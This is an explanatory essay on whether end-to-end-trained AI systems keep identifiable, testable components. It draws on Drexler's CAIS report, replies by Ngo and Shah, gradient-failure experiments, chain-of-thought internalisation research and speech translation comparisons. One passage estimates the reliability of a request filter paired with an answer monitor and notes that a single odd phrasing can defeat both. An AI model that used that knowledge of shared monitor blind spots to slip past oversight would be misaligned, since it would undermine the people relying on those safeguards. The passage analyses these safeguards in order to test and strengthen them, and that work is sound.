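# Can end-to-end training scale to very broad AI systems while their component functions stay identifiable and testable?

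## The question, and what engineers gain from testable components

End-to-end training builds a machine-learning system by using a single training signal, computed from the system's final output, to adjust all the learned parts together. Engineers usually build complicated products differently. A team that makes an aircraft or an operating system divides it into components with distinct functions, defines the interfaces through which they exchange information, and tests each component separately before putting them together. A system built this way may well contain neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on large numbers of learned weights, but the engineers still decide what each part is for. In end-to-end training, the optimisation determines what each part does, and the resulting division of labour need not be one that a person would recognise.

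End-to-end training has done well on many single tasks. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, asked whether it would also work for systems that do nearly everything, and what engineering would lose if it did. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that general AI would most naturally take the form of many task-focused services that call on one another, rather than one all-purpose agent. End-to-end training seemed to challenge that view. Combined with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, it had produced startling advances in game play, locomotion and the design of neural networks. The resulting systems did have parts, such as different kinds of network for images and sequences and an external memory for long-term storage, but none of these corresponded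 to a task that a user or an engineer would name.

Drexler asked what would follow if end-to-end training of black-box systems (systems whose behaviour can be observed but whose internal functions cannot be read off from the design) scaled to extremely broad capabilities, with low development costs and high product quality. Advanced AI systems might then lack the engineering affordances of differentiated ones (the things a design lets engineers do, such as testing or replacing one part). In particular, the functions of components "might not be identifiable, separable, and subject to intensive training and testing".

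If the premise is false, broad systems will keep recognisable parts because systems built that way work better or cost less. The conclusion could also fail even if the premise is true, since it is worded as "might not" rather than "cannot". Researchers may locate functions in a network after training it, or train it so that particular functions end up in places they chose. Most of Drexler's argument concerns the premise.

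### One error signal, two parts

A toy braking assistant with two learned components shows why joint training tends to blur the roles of parts. An estimator turns a camera reading *x* into the speed *z* at which the car is closing on the vehicle ahead, and a controller turns *z* into a brake pressure *y*. Each has one weight, so that *z* = *ax* and *y* = *bz*. With *x* = 2, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 3, the estimator gives a closing speed of 1 metre per second, which is correct. The controller gives a pressure of 3 when 5 is needed, so the fault is entirely in the controller.

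End-to-end training starts from the final error, *y* − 5 = −2, and from a loss that grows with it, *L* = ½(*y* − 5)². The chain rule of calculus carries the error backwards through the system:

- for the controller's weight, ∂*L*/∂*b* = (*y* − 5)·*z* = −2;
- for the information at the interface, ∂*L*/∂*z* = (*y* − 5)·*b* = −6;
- for the estimator's weight, ∂*L*/∂*a* = (*y* − 5)·*b*·*x* = −12.

A training step moves each weight slightly against its derivative. With a step size of 0.01, *b* rises from 3 to 3.02 and *a* from 0.5 to 0.62. On the same reading, the pressure is now about 3.74, so the system as a whole has improved. But the estimator, which had been right, now overstates the closing speed by 24 per cent.

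Nothing in the loss requires *z* to be in metres per second. If the right pressure is always 2.5 times the camera reading, any pair of weights with *ab* = 2.5 gives exactly the right pressure. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 5, *z* is the true speed. With *a* = 2.5 and *b* = 1, *z* is five times the true speed, and the controller passes it on unchanged. If training ends with the second pair and an engineer later swaps in a better estimator that reports the true speed, the controller receives a fifth of the value it needs, and the car brakes with a fifth of the right pressure.

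Separate training would have corrected only the controller, because *z* already matched the measured closing speed. But someone must decide in advance that *z* should represent closing speed, and must collect measurements of it. In a real network, *z* is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and after joint training it may carry useful information that no engineer thought to specify, such as the brake lights two cars ahead. Much of the case for end-to-end training rests on that possibility, though joint training can also fail outright, as Tobias Glasmachers found in experiments with small networks.

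### Three properties that can come apart

In ordinary engineering, the properties in Drexler's conclusion occur together. A mechanic can point to the fuel pump, take it out, and run it on a bench. In a trained network, these properties need separate definitions. A function is *identifiable* when engineers can say which part of the system performs it and check that claim. A part is *separable* when engineers can remove, replace or retrain it with little effect on functions other than its own. *Component testing* means testing a part against its own specification, apart from the rest of the system. Drexler couples testing with intensive training of the same part, which is reasonable because both require giving the part chosen inputs and judging its outputs.

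Researchers can identify what a component does and still be unable to remove it cleanly or test it separately. Suppose they disable a group of units in a language model, a procedure called ablation, and the model can no longer add two-digit numbers. Further checks confirm that the units carry out the addition. If the same units also help with calendar dates and rhyme, removing them would damage those abilities too. And if the units receive and emit vectors that have no meaning outside the network, nobody can specify a correct output to test against.

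A part may also be separable while its function stays unknown. Engineers might delete a parallel branch of a network and see no measurable drop in performance on any of their benchmarks. They still would not know what the branch was for, if anything, so they would have no specification to test it against.

Component testing without the other properties is the least obvious case. A driving network might have an extra output that reports the lane's position, and engineers might test the layers leading to that output on thousands of labelled road images. The steering output draws on the same layers, but it need not use the reported lane and may rely on some other signal of the road's edge. The lane tests do test a component, but they do not establish which part finds the lane for steering, and retraining the shared layers would disturb the steering too. A good score on the lane output is easily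 mistaken for evidence about how the car will steer.

### What testing by component saves

The simplest gain is that engineers need fewer tests. Suppose a system has three modules, each of which must handle 20 conditions. Testing the modules separately takes 3 × 20 = 60 tests. If engineers can only run the whole system, and cannot rule out interactions between conditions in different modules, they have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations to test.

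Sixty tests are enough only if each module responds only to its own conditions and to correct information arriving through its interface. Few engineers would rely on those tests alone. They would also test neighbouring modules together. A chain of three modules has two interfaces with 400 combinations each, which adds 800 tests. The total of 860 is still about a tenth of 8,000. The saving recurs with each new version, because after changing one module engineers repeat only its own tests and those at its interfaces, whereas a change to an undivided system means that all 8,000 combinations need checking again.

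Both the gain from testable components and the catch are larger when failures are rare. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of other trials, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, an engineer needs enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. That takes about 3/*p* trials, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Showing a failure rate below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials, all without failure and all drawn from conditions like those of actual use.

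Now suppose that the system has two safeguards, a filter that screens incoming requests and a monitor that inspects the answers, and that harm follows only when both fail on the same request. If they fail independently, the joint failure rate stays below one in a million as long as each fails less than once in a thousand requests. Showing that takes about 3,000 clean trials of each safeguard, or 6,000 in total instead of 3 million. The combined result still holds with 95 per cent confidence. If the joint rate were one in a million or worse, at least one safeguard would have a failure rate of one in a thousand or worse, and that safeguard would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of completing its 3,000 trials without a failure.

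Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the filter fails on one request in a thousand, and the monitor fails on 10 per cent of those requests, perhaps because they learned from similar data and the same odd phrasing defeats both. The joint failure rate is then one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate that multiplication gives, though still a tenth of the filter's rate alone. Testing each safeguard separately cannot reveal this overlap, because the monitor's failure rate over all requests may be one in a thousand with or without it.

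Directly measuring how often the filter and the monitor fail together loses the saving from testing them separately. To show that the monitor fails on fewer than one in a thousand of the requests that defeat the filter, an engineer needs about 3,000 such requests. If the filter fails once in a thousand requests, collecting them takes about 3 million ordinary requests. Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, argued more generally in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical estimates of reliability require impractical amounts of testing for software on which lives depend. They also argued that no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently when failure rates are very low.

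Engineers with access to the parts have an imperfect alternative to running the 3 million trials. They can search for requests that fool the filter and run the monitor on those, which gives an estimate of the overlap for the kinds of failure they know how to provoke. They can also train the safeguards on different data to make shared failures less likely. Both measures require the filter and the monitor to be distinct, accessible parts, so engineers testing a black box can only run the trials.

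### Why Drexler doubted the premise

Drexler did not think that developers of broad systems would be forced to accept this loss. End-to-end training needs an output and an objective for scoring it, but a general system would hold conversations, guide vehicles, do AI research and perform many other tasks. He asked what inputs, internal architecture, outputs and objectives would ensure that each task was trained efficiently and well. Diverse tasks involve many end-to-end relationships, and he found it implausible that witty conversation and skilful driving would both develop best through reinforcement learning applied to one undivided system.

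His next reason was that transfer, the use of what a system learns on one task to help with another, was weak. Researchers were then struggling to get networks to benefit from training across several similar video games, so it seemed unlikely that learning radically different tasks in one undifferentiated system would bring a compelling advantage.

Drexler also argued that focused competencies are more useful when many applications share them. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely encounter children running after balls, which is common on playgrounds. A component that models human behaviour, trained in depth across many settings, would bring that knowledge to the driving task. A system for theoretical physics might likewise do better to use a strong mathematical component than to rediscover the mathematics. He regarded such reuse as a powerful form of transfer learning.

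These reasons rest on the view that broad tasks divide naturally into distinct parts. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another, people learn them in parallel, and a manager who coordinates them needs only a limited part of what each specialist knows. Drexler expected machine learning to divide along the same lines. He thought a black box that performed such a task would have the same divisions inside it, hidden from view. He cited a translation network that sent fragments of sentences to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks, which had specialised without anyone assigning them roles.

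These reasons differ in strength. The translation network is evidence that networks can divide labour among their parts during training, but its experts specialised in what Drexler called peculiar aspects of text, so it is weaker evidence that engineers could name the parts and write specifications for them. The playground argument is mainly about data, because a single network trained on both roads and playgrounds might acquire the same knowledge without a separate component for it. The argument from many objectives holds only while no single objective gives useful training for many tasks at once.

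Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler at length, drew the opposite conclusion from reuse. In *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services, Drexler's name for his model), Ngo (2019) replied that if many services need the same faculties, unifying them in one system would likely be more efficient than keeping them apart. Ngo also doubted that complex tasks split cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that drew on conversations, essays and wide background knowledge and changed as he wrote, and he could not see how separate services would divide that work. He did not deny that advanced systems might be modular, but he objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects with the others. He argued that people are not clever enough to know which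 internal structures work best, so a developer who insists on comprehensible ones will lose to one who lets training find them. If he is right, a broad system could have many modules and still not be identifiable in the sense that engineering needs.

### Opaque components in a transparent system

Drexler looked for ways to control AI systems at the boundaries between components, because he thought it unwise to assume that the inner workings of neural networks would ever become transparent. A component cannot use or pass on information that it never received in training or in operation, however it encodes its messages. It can infer some things it was never given, but inference has limits. For example, nobody could deduce a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language.

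Engineers can also influence which capabilities a system develops internally. If they train it with access to an efficient external resource, such as a physical simulator, and under suitable pressure to economise, it will not develop an equivalent capability of its own. Each use of the simulator then appears as a call to an identifiable component, which engineers can train and test separately. They can also monitor the calls. For a system that organises food production, calls to food preparation and delivery services would be reasonable, but a request for help synthesising neurotoxins should raise an alarm. Engineers can check whether an opaque vector contains a given kind of information by training another network to extract it.

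Drexler suggested trying these measures but explicitly did not claim that any was necessary or sufficient. The simulator proposal is the most useful for identifying component functions, but it also depends on the strongest condition. A large network with spare capacity may be under little pressure to economise, and could learn its own rough simulator while still calling the official one. All the measures become less effective if joint training changes what passes through the interfaces, as it did in the braking example.

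### Shah's reply and the crossover point

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wrote the summary through which many people came to know the report. In a post also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah (2019) accepted that structured systems tend to arrive sooner and need less computation, but rejected the inference that they would stay ahead. He concluded from deep learning that where developers can do something end to end, the result works better than a structured approach. That had happened in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be happening in robotics.

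In a later email exchange, Shah said more exactly that, for any particular task, an opaque, well-integrated system will outperform a transparent, modular collection of services, given enough computation, data and model size. He limited this claim to performance on the task itself. He agreed with Drexler that the structured system would generalise better to situations unlike those in the training data, with gains in robustness, flexibility and transfer.

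The concession matters more than it may seem to, because Drexler's premise is about product quality, not benchmark scores. A system can outperform another on its training distribution and still be the worse product if its customers meet many cases outside that distribution. How much the concession matters depends on the application and on whether broad training data leaves many cases uncovered.

Shah gave three reasons for his claim besides the record of deep learning. He argued that academics who work across disciplines often contribute things specialists miss by bringing intuitions from one field into another. He also argued that people's implicit models of one another are far better than psychology's explicit theories, despite all the work on those theories. Finally, he granted that people solve large problems in a highly structured way, but suspected that limits on human data, computation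 and brain size force them to. All three reasons are analogies, as he more or less acknowledged when he said he relied on evidence and intuitions. The record of deep learning up to 2019 consisted of fairly narrow tasks.

Drexler answered that direct links between competencies such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek are likely to be sparse because of the nature of the tasks, regardless of the limits of human minds. Shah thought the sparseness did reflect human limits, but said he did not know how to argue the point further. The question is at least partly empirical. One participant in the online discussion suggested connecting the internal layers of two networks with different tasks, such as playing a video game and translating Greek, and measuring how strong the connecting weights become under training. Strong connections would suggest that each network's internal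 processing is useful for the other's task.

Drexler and Shah also disagreed about how integration affects control. Drexler held that any mechanism that integrates skills inside an opaque agent would work equally well for integrating a relatively transparent system of services. The services could exchange opaque vectors, and developers could jointly train combinations that are used often. Shah replied that the more closely services are integrated in this way, the harder it becomes to reason about what information each one lacks, and Drexler's boundary controls depend on that reasoning. The braking example supports Shah's point, because a few steps of joint training are enough to change what an interface means without changing its form.

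Two years after his summary, Shah replaced the unqualified claim with one about thresholds. For each task, there is some level of data, model size and computation beyond which an end-to-end system outperforms a structured one on the training distribution. Below this crossover point, the structured system typically does better. Shah expected harder tasks to have higher crossover points. As data, model size and computation grow, end-to-end systems take over tasks that structured systems used to perform, while developers build new structured systems for still harder tasks. So at any given time, structured systems perform the most complex tasks that AI can do. Shah expected this pattern to hold until AI reached roughly human level and a little beyond, and made no prediction after that.

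This version leaves much of Drexler's position intact, since structured systems would still lead on the hardest feasible tasks for as long as the pattern holds. It is also hard to refute, because where a structured system still wins, the crossover point may simply lie ahead. Evidence against Shah would be a task on which the gap fails to close as resources grow. Tasks with scarce data are a natural place to look, because *R* combines quantities that grow at different rates. Money buys computation and larger models more readily than it buys examples of very rare events.

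Later developments fit the moving frontier reasonably well. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects cases in which developers absorbed a multi-component system into a single model. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero combined the two in one network and, after 72 hours of training on four specialised chips, beat its predecessor by 100 games to none. Similarly, users of language models found that asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt improved the answers, and OpenAI then trained its o1 model to reason this way without the prompt.

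The same analysis describes movement in the other direction. As new models appear, developers keep building new systems around them, such as ones that search a database for relevant documents and add them to a question before the model answers it. Schiestle and Imbrie suggest that training everything in one model may be more efficient, while a system of components may be easier to extend. They illustrate a pathway with cases but do not measure how often developers take it. Merging the networks may not account for all of AlphaGo Zero's gain over AlphaGo, because AlphaGo Zero also trained without the records of human games that AlphaGo started from. The merged network still gave its suggested moves and its evaluations as separate outputs, so engineers could still test each one, but they could no longer replace the part behind one without affecting the other.

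### What language models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report appeared. These models train on one objective, predicting the next piece of text, which turned out to be useful training for a great many tasks. This at least partly answered Drexler's question about which inputs and objectives could possibly serve a general system. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum more than four years after the report, argues that the report's main flaw was neglecting such foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many uses. According to the essay, the report gave the general impression that a separate model would be trained from scratch for each task in the economy.

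Drexler reviewed the report section by section in 2023. He had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that a single system could translate, summarise, converse, write code and answer medical questions. He wrote that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that unitary systems would be excessively complex. He kept his larger claim, arguing that developers still specialise general models through further training and prompts, and that practical applications still tend to combine several models and tools.

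Services in a language model need not have separate components, though his update treats them as though they did. Translation and programming are distinct services, each with inputs and outputs that engineers can test thoroughly, but both run on the same weights. Engineers cannot remove translation from such a model and leave programming intact, and when they retrain the model to translate better, they have to test its programming again.

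## Small networks in which training everything at once fails

Joint training improved the braking assistant as a whole but degraded one of its components. In some other small systems, it achieves nothing. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, looked for such cases because he doubted that end-to-end training would scale to systems with many distinct modules (components). He argued that designers use a great deal of knowledge to choose the modules, then throw it away by training everything from random weights on one final error.

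### Stacks of a 94-weight module

His test module receives one of ten symbols, written as ten numbers of which one is 1 and the rest are 0, and must reproduce it at the output after passing it through a bottleneck of four units. Four on-off units can form 16 patterns, so the first layer can turn each symbol into its own four-bit code and the second layer can decode it. The module has 94 adjustable numbers, made up of 40 weights into the bottleneck, 40 out of it and 14 constant offsets. A single module learns the task easily.

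Glasmachers then chained several of these modules, each with its own weights, and trained the chain on its final output alone. The correct output was still the original symbol. Training time rose roughly tenfold with each added module. With five modules, 8 of 10 runs had not solved the task after a billion gradient computations, although the whole chain had only 470 weights.

He also stacked the modules on top of an ordinary network for recognising handwritten digits, which reaches about 99.3 per cent accuracy by itself. Adding one module kept accuracy near 99 per cent but made training much slower. With two modules, only 3 of 10 runs learned to tell all ten digits apart, and with three modules only one did. With four, learning stopped altogether, and the image filters closest to the data stayed near their random starting values. When the digit network started with well-tuned filters, training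 left them intact, but the system still learned nothing.

The digit result depends somewhat on the stopping rule. Glasmachers ended each run after 20 passes through the data without improvement, and with a limit of 10 passes even the single-module version often failed. Chains in the first experiment did eventually learn after very long training, so some of the digit runs might also have learned with longer training.

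### Why an untrained module blocks its neighbours

To improve a weight, training needs inputs that differ between examples and an error signal that indicates which way to move the weight, but random modules degrade both.

Suppose every weight in a module has size 0.5, with random signs, and the ten outputs are still close to an even 0.1 each. The bottleneck units squash their inputs into the range 0 to 1 with a slope of at most 1/4. The output layer turns scores into probabilities and scales differences by about 1/10. Together with the weights, these two layers shrink the difference between any two inputs to at most about a quarter of its size. After four modules, less than half a per cent of the difference remains. As the error signal travels back, it shrinks in the same way.

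The last module therefore receives almost the same input whichever symbol entered the chain. The best it can do is give each symbol a probability of 0.1. The corrections then cancel, because for any given output, one example in ten pushes the probability up by 0.9 and the other nine each push it down by 0.1. Earlier modules receive only a small error signal, whose direction depends as much on the random weights in between as on the task. Glasmachers used a training method that adapts the step size for each weight, which can make up for a small gradient but not for an uninformative one. When he trained and froze the other modules first, each remaining module could learn.

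### Two modules that wait for each other

In the second series of experiments, the modules have different jobs. In the board game RoboRally, players program a robot's next five moves before it makes any of them. Glasmachers used a simplified version with 24 reachable states, in which 25 of the 1,024 possible programs reach the goal. One module, the world model, learns to predict where each action leads and what reward it brings. Another, the action selector, adjusts its five moves to increase the predicted reward. The robot then carries out a program, and the world model learns from what happened.

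When all the modules were trained together, only 47 of 100 runs succeeded. In the others, the robot settled into turning on the spot, which avoids penalties. Each module learned flawlessly when trained alone. In joint training, the selector needed an accurate world model to plan with, but the model could become accurate only if the selector explored. Training the world model on random moves before training the selector solved the problem.

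This is weaker evidence against end-to-end training than the stacks are, because the world model had its own training signal, the observed outcomes. It does show that parts learning at the same time can hold each other back even if they don't share a single final error. Glasmachers acknowledged that random exploration is often inefficient, so his remedy may not work in larger worlds. He offered no general replacement for end-to-end training, called his problems "somewhat contrived", and left open whether networks for real tasks would have the same limits.

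### Measuring the signal in the gradient

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) measures how much useful information the final error contains. The network takes *k* small images, each showing a straight line that slopes up or down, and determines whether the number of downward slopes is even or odd. One sub-network gives each image a score, and another combines the scores. The end-to-end version is trained on the final answer alone, while training for the decomposed version also compares each score with the line's true slope.

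The decomposed version learned quickly for every number of images tested. End-to-end training worked with one or two images but failed completely with three or more, even when given 20,000 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the decomposed version.

Partial knowledge doesn't help answer an even-or-odd question, so someone who knows two of three slopes still has to guess. Suppose an untrained image network guesses slopes correctly 55 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.1 with the truth. The signal from the final answer about how to read one image is then multiplied by 0.1 for every other image, which leaves a tenth of it with two images, a hundredth with three and a thousandth with four.

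To measure this in the real network, they multiplied the correct answer *h* (+1 or −1) by the gradient *g* of the network's output for each example. The signal is the squared length of the average, ‖E[*hg*]‖², and the noise is the spread of single examples around it, E‖*hg* − E[*hg*]‖². With three or more images, the signal-to-noise ratio at the random starting point was so small that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic could hide the signal. A theorem for an idealised version, with normally distributed inputs and a linear rule for the slope, likewise shows that the information in the gradient shrinks exponentially with *k*. They took the measurements before training, so the results explain why learning fails to start but are of little use for predicting how a network that can already read slopes slightly would learn.

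Decomposition can also help just by removing noise. In another experiment, a network reads a news item about one stock and divides money among up to 500 stocks. Training on total profit and training on the label of the relevant stock push the weights in the same direction on average. But the profit signal includes the random movements of all the other stocks, which at the start multiplies its variance by roughly the number of stocks. In both experiments the advantage comes from extra labels, and somebody has to know which intermediate quantity to label.

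### How many examples a rare failure needs

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) claimed that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than training through components with a clear meaning, such as a vehicle detector. Both were researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

They start by noting that confirming a very low failure rate takes a huge number of trials, and that learning to achieve it probably takes far more. If a component fails only when *T* separate faults occur together, and earlier faults raise the chance of the next by at most a factor *c*, the component's failure rate is at most *cᵀ* times the product of the separate fault rates. With three faults at one in a million each and *c* = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 in 10¹⁸. By their formula, about 16 million examples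 without any of the three faults would establish this bound with 95 per cent confidence, whereas an undivided system would need something like 10¹⁸ examples.

The arithmetic is the same as for the filter and the monitor, and it has the same weakness. The saving depends on *c*, which they assume and do not measure. They make a reasonable case for one pair of events, since a car directly ahead is easier to detect than one at the edge of the picture. That reasoning would not cover heavy snow that degrades both camera and radar.

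Their bound for the complete system also includes a residual term, the chance that the system fails although every component works. They assume this chance is close to zero and give an exploding tyre as an example of such a failure. But the term also covers failures caused by mismatched interfaces between working components, and only trials of the complete system can measure how often those occur. Showing that the residual is below one in 10¹⁸ would take as many trials as the end-to-end system needs. So the argument supports component testing where engineers have good grounds for both assumptions. But most of it concerns proving that failures are rare, and it gives little reason to expect an end-to-end system to fail to learn.

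### What later practice changed

Developers routinely train networks with dozens of layers end to end, so a tenfold rise per module cannot apply to deep networks in general. Most of these networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These let an untrained layer pass its input on largely unchanged and let the error signal travel back around the layer. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a layer so that differences neither fade nor push units to their limits. Glasmachers's modules had neither feature. A residual connection around each one would have almost solved his task before training began, because the right answer was the input itself. His stacks show how random parts can block one another, but they are a poor guide to how many parts a well-designed network can have.

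Residual connections do not always solve the problem. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, analysed a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its untrained layers turned varied inputs into nearly the same value, and ordinary residual connections would have carried that value forward until it overwhelmed the useful signal. They avoided this with gates that let each layer act only at the positions where it is needed.

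With pretraining, most of the network is no longer random when training on the final task begins. Glasmachers recommended pretrained vision networks, although his tuned filters show that pretraining one part may not be enough while the rest is random. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes a small transformer whose gradient vanished when researchers trained it directly on an even-or-odd task. Starting from a model already trained on an easier task avoided the problem.

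None of this removes the difficulty of learning pure parity. The answer for each string of *d* bits is whether a hidden subset of its positions contains an odd number of ones, and the learner must find which of the 2*ᵈ* possible subsets it is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the gradient's variance across the possible subsets is at most *G*²/2*ᵈ*, where *G* bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. The proof covers any differentiable network, with or without residual connections. In their experiments, progress stopped at around 30 bits. Pretraining on other data cannot reveal an arbitrary subset either, whereas a network pretrained on images might well already recognise slopes.

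The result has limits. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extended it to finite training sets, but the proofs assume that the learner sees only averaged gradients with small errors that an adversary may choose. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, solves the noise-free problem from about *d* examples. Parity is also unusual in that a nearly correct solution does no better than chance, whereas a language model that has learned a little grammar already predicts text better than one that has learned none.

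### Parity with the steps supplied

With 30 bits and a hidden subset of 16, there are about 145 million possible subsets, and a guess with 15 of the 16 positions right matches the answer only half the time. The task is easier if the training data also include intermediate results, starting with the parity of each of eight pairs. To learn each one, the network has to find the right pair among only 435. Each later result combines two earlier ones, and the last is the answer. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct earlier steps. If the model has to generate the steps itself, it still needs few updates, as long as it can check them with extra data.

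Revealing only part of the solution can also make a task learnable. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) studies chains of three-bit parities. Supervised training fails to learn these from a number of examples proportional to the chain's length. Showing the model the preceding steps reduces the task to a two-bit parity, which it can learn from about that many examples. The line drawings also became unlearnable when the number of images rose from two to three.

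Theorists have also asked how much showing the intermediate steps reduces the number of training examples needed when computation is unlimited. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, considered a single rule that a system applies *T* times to its own output. If training shows every step, the number of examples needed does not depend on *T*. If it shows only the final answer, the number can stay constant or grow at practically any rate up to proportional to *T*, depending on the family of rules. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) shows that hiding the steps multiplies the number of examples needed by at most roughly the chain's length divided by the permitted error. Neither paper finds the exponential gap that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua claimed, but they were certifying extremely rare failures with the help of independence assumptions.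 These results concern learning one repeated rule, which is simpler than a pipeline of different components.

Learning from final answers alone can also take much more computation than learning each step. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) notes that for some simple rules, learning from final answers is computationally hard under standard assumptions, even though learning each step is efficient. However, learning the steps is not always easier. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs rules whose final output is always the same, so an end-to-end learner needs no examples, while learning the individual step takes many.

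### Learning in steps without keeping the parts

Even when decomposition makes a task learnable, the trained system may not contain the corresponding components. The braking assistant example shows that a correct final output does not guarantee that they are there, and a network that learned with the steps supplied can lose those steps in later training.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained small transformers on tasks such as keeping a running total that wraps around at seven, over up to 25 steps. Training on final totals alone failed, but training on every intermediate total succeeded. They then removed the intermediate totals from the training examples one at a time, and many of the networks learned to give the final total immediately. On inputs from a different distribution, these networks did worse than networks that still wrote out the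 steps.

Wide networks absorbed the 25 steps more reliably than deep ones with the same number of weights, and in some cases a single layer sufficed, so the steps did not simply move into 25 successive layers. In the proof for parity, the trained network forms one weighted sum of the input bits and applies a fixed function that gives 0 for even sums and 1 for odd ones. This calculation contains none of the partial parities that made learning possible, so an engineer has no component to find, replace or test against them.

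Written steps may also be a poor guide to what a network does without them, because it need not follow the same steps when it answers at once. Tsilivis and colleagues trained single models that could either write out all the steps or answer at once, by mixing training examples with long and short chains of steps.

On some tasks, the intermediate steps have to stay outside the network. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to combine a long list of rearrangements into a single one, writing down the running result after each. The models solved every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the written results before the final answer. A single pass through a fixed number of layers cannot combine the rearrangements once the list grows long enough. An engineer can intercept and check the written steps if they are readable,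 as they were here, but the theory does not require them to be.

Huang and colleagues provide the clearest case of internal parts that stay identifiable. They too removed the written steps during training, and their four-layer transformer reached 100 per cent accuracy on the 30-bit problem without them. Each layer had learned to select exactly the pairs of inputs needed for its own level of the calculation, so an observer could tell which layer did what. But the researchers had used the known structure of the solution to fix the gates and limit which inputs each position could use. The division of labour between the layers therefore came from the design, and training found the right inputs for each layer.

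## Speech translation and voice assistants: chained models against single models

Engineers still build speech systems either as separate components or as a single trained model, and researchers test both designs on the same recordings. In a chained system, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, a text model translates the transcript or writes a reply to it, and, if the output must be spoken, a synthesiser turns the text into sound. The models are trained separately and exchange ordinary text. A direct system takes in audio and produces the translation or reply without passing a transcript between components.

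Most recent direct systems are speech language models. Developers connect an audio encoder, often taken from an existing recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper, to a language model through an adapter, which converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process. The encoder and language model are still separate components, but people cannot read the vectors passed between them, and nothing guarantees that the encoder does all the recognising and the language model all the rest.

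### One sentence through both designs

Suppose a guest phones a hotel in Berlin and says in English, "I can't come on Friday." The line is poor, and the speech recogniser gives "can" a probability of 55 per cent and "can't" 45 per cent, so it outputs "I can come on Friday." The translator correctly translates that text as "Ich kann am Freitag kommen." The German sounds fluent, so the receptionist has no reason to doubt it.

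The transcript also omits the pause, the irritation and the voice. If the guest's husband had called out the same words from across the room, the translator would have received the same text. Designers can add alternative wordings, speaker labels or pause marks to the transcript, but they have to decide in advance what to include.

A direct model receives the whole recording. Its internal vectors can preserve the uncertainty about "can't" along with the pause and tone that suggest a refusal, so it has a better chance of getting the sentence right. If it gets the sentence wrong, though, an engineer cannot look up whether it misrecognised or mistranslated the word.

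*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) defines the acoustic surplus as the information about the correct answer that the audio contains but the transcript leaves out. It equals *I*(*A*; *Y*) − *I*(*T*; *Y*), where *A* is the audio, *T* is the transcript, *Y* is the correct answer, and *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The surplus cannot be negative, because the recogniser computes *T* from *A* alone. It is close to zero for finding the topic of a news story and larger for detecting sarcasm. Drexler's controls at the boundaries between components rely on this kind of loss.

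### Which design translates better

*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 13 language pairs and 16 sets of recordings. It tested 22 systems, all with fewer than 32 billion parameters: 12 chains, six speech language models and four speech models that translate directly without a language model. It scored the translations mainly with xCOMET, an automatic estimate of quality on a scale up to 100. Chains were the most reliable overall, although the best speech language models equalled or beat them in several conditions. The four models without a language model came last.

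That overall result reflects both the design and the language model inside it. When Papi and colleagues held the language model roughly constant, the direct design did better. Qwen3-Omni, a speech language model, outscored a chain of Whisper and the text model Qwen3 by between 1.0 and 3.6 points in all seven comparisons on ordinary speech. Chains with other recognisers beat Qwen3-Omni in two of the seven, by about half a point. Qwen3-Omni had extra training to connect speech with language, whereas the chains combined off-the-shelf models. The result therefore shows what joint training can add, but not that it is a cheaper way to achieve the same improvement.

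Human judges rated the two designs similarly. Native speakers scored 60 items in each of eight language pairs, giving a chained system an average of 81.7 out of 100 and the speech language model Voxtral 80.4. The chained system scored higher in all three directions into English, and Voxtral scored higher in three of the five from English.

Difficult recordings favoured different designs:

- In noise, nearly all the speech language models held up at least as well as the chains. Recognisers often invented text, and the language models behind them, with no access to the audio, passed the inventions on or made them worse.
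- With emotional speech, chains were steadier than every speech language model except Qwen3-Omni, even though their translators had no access to the speaker's tone.
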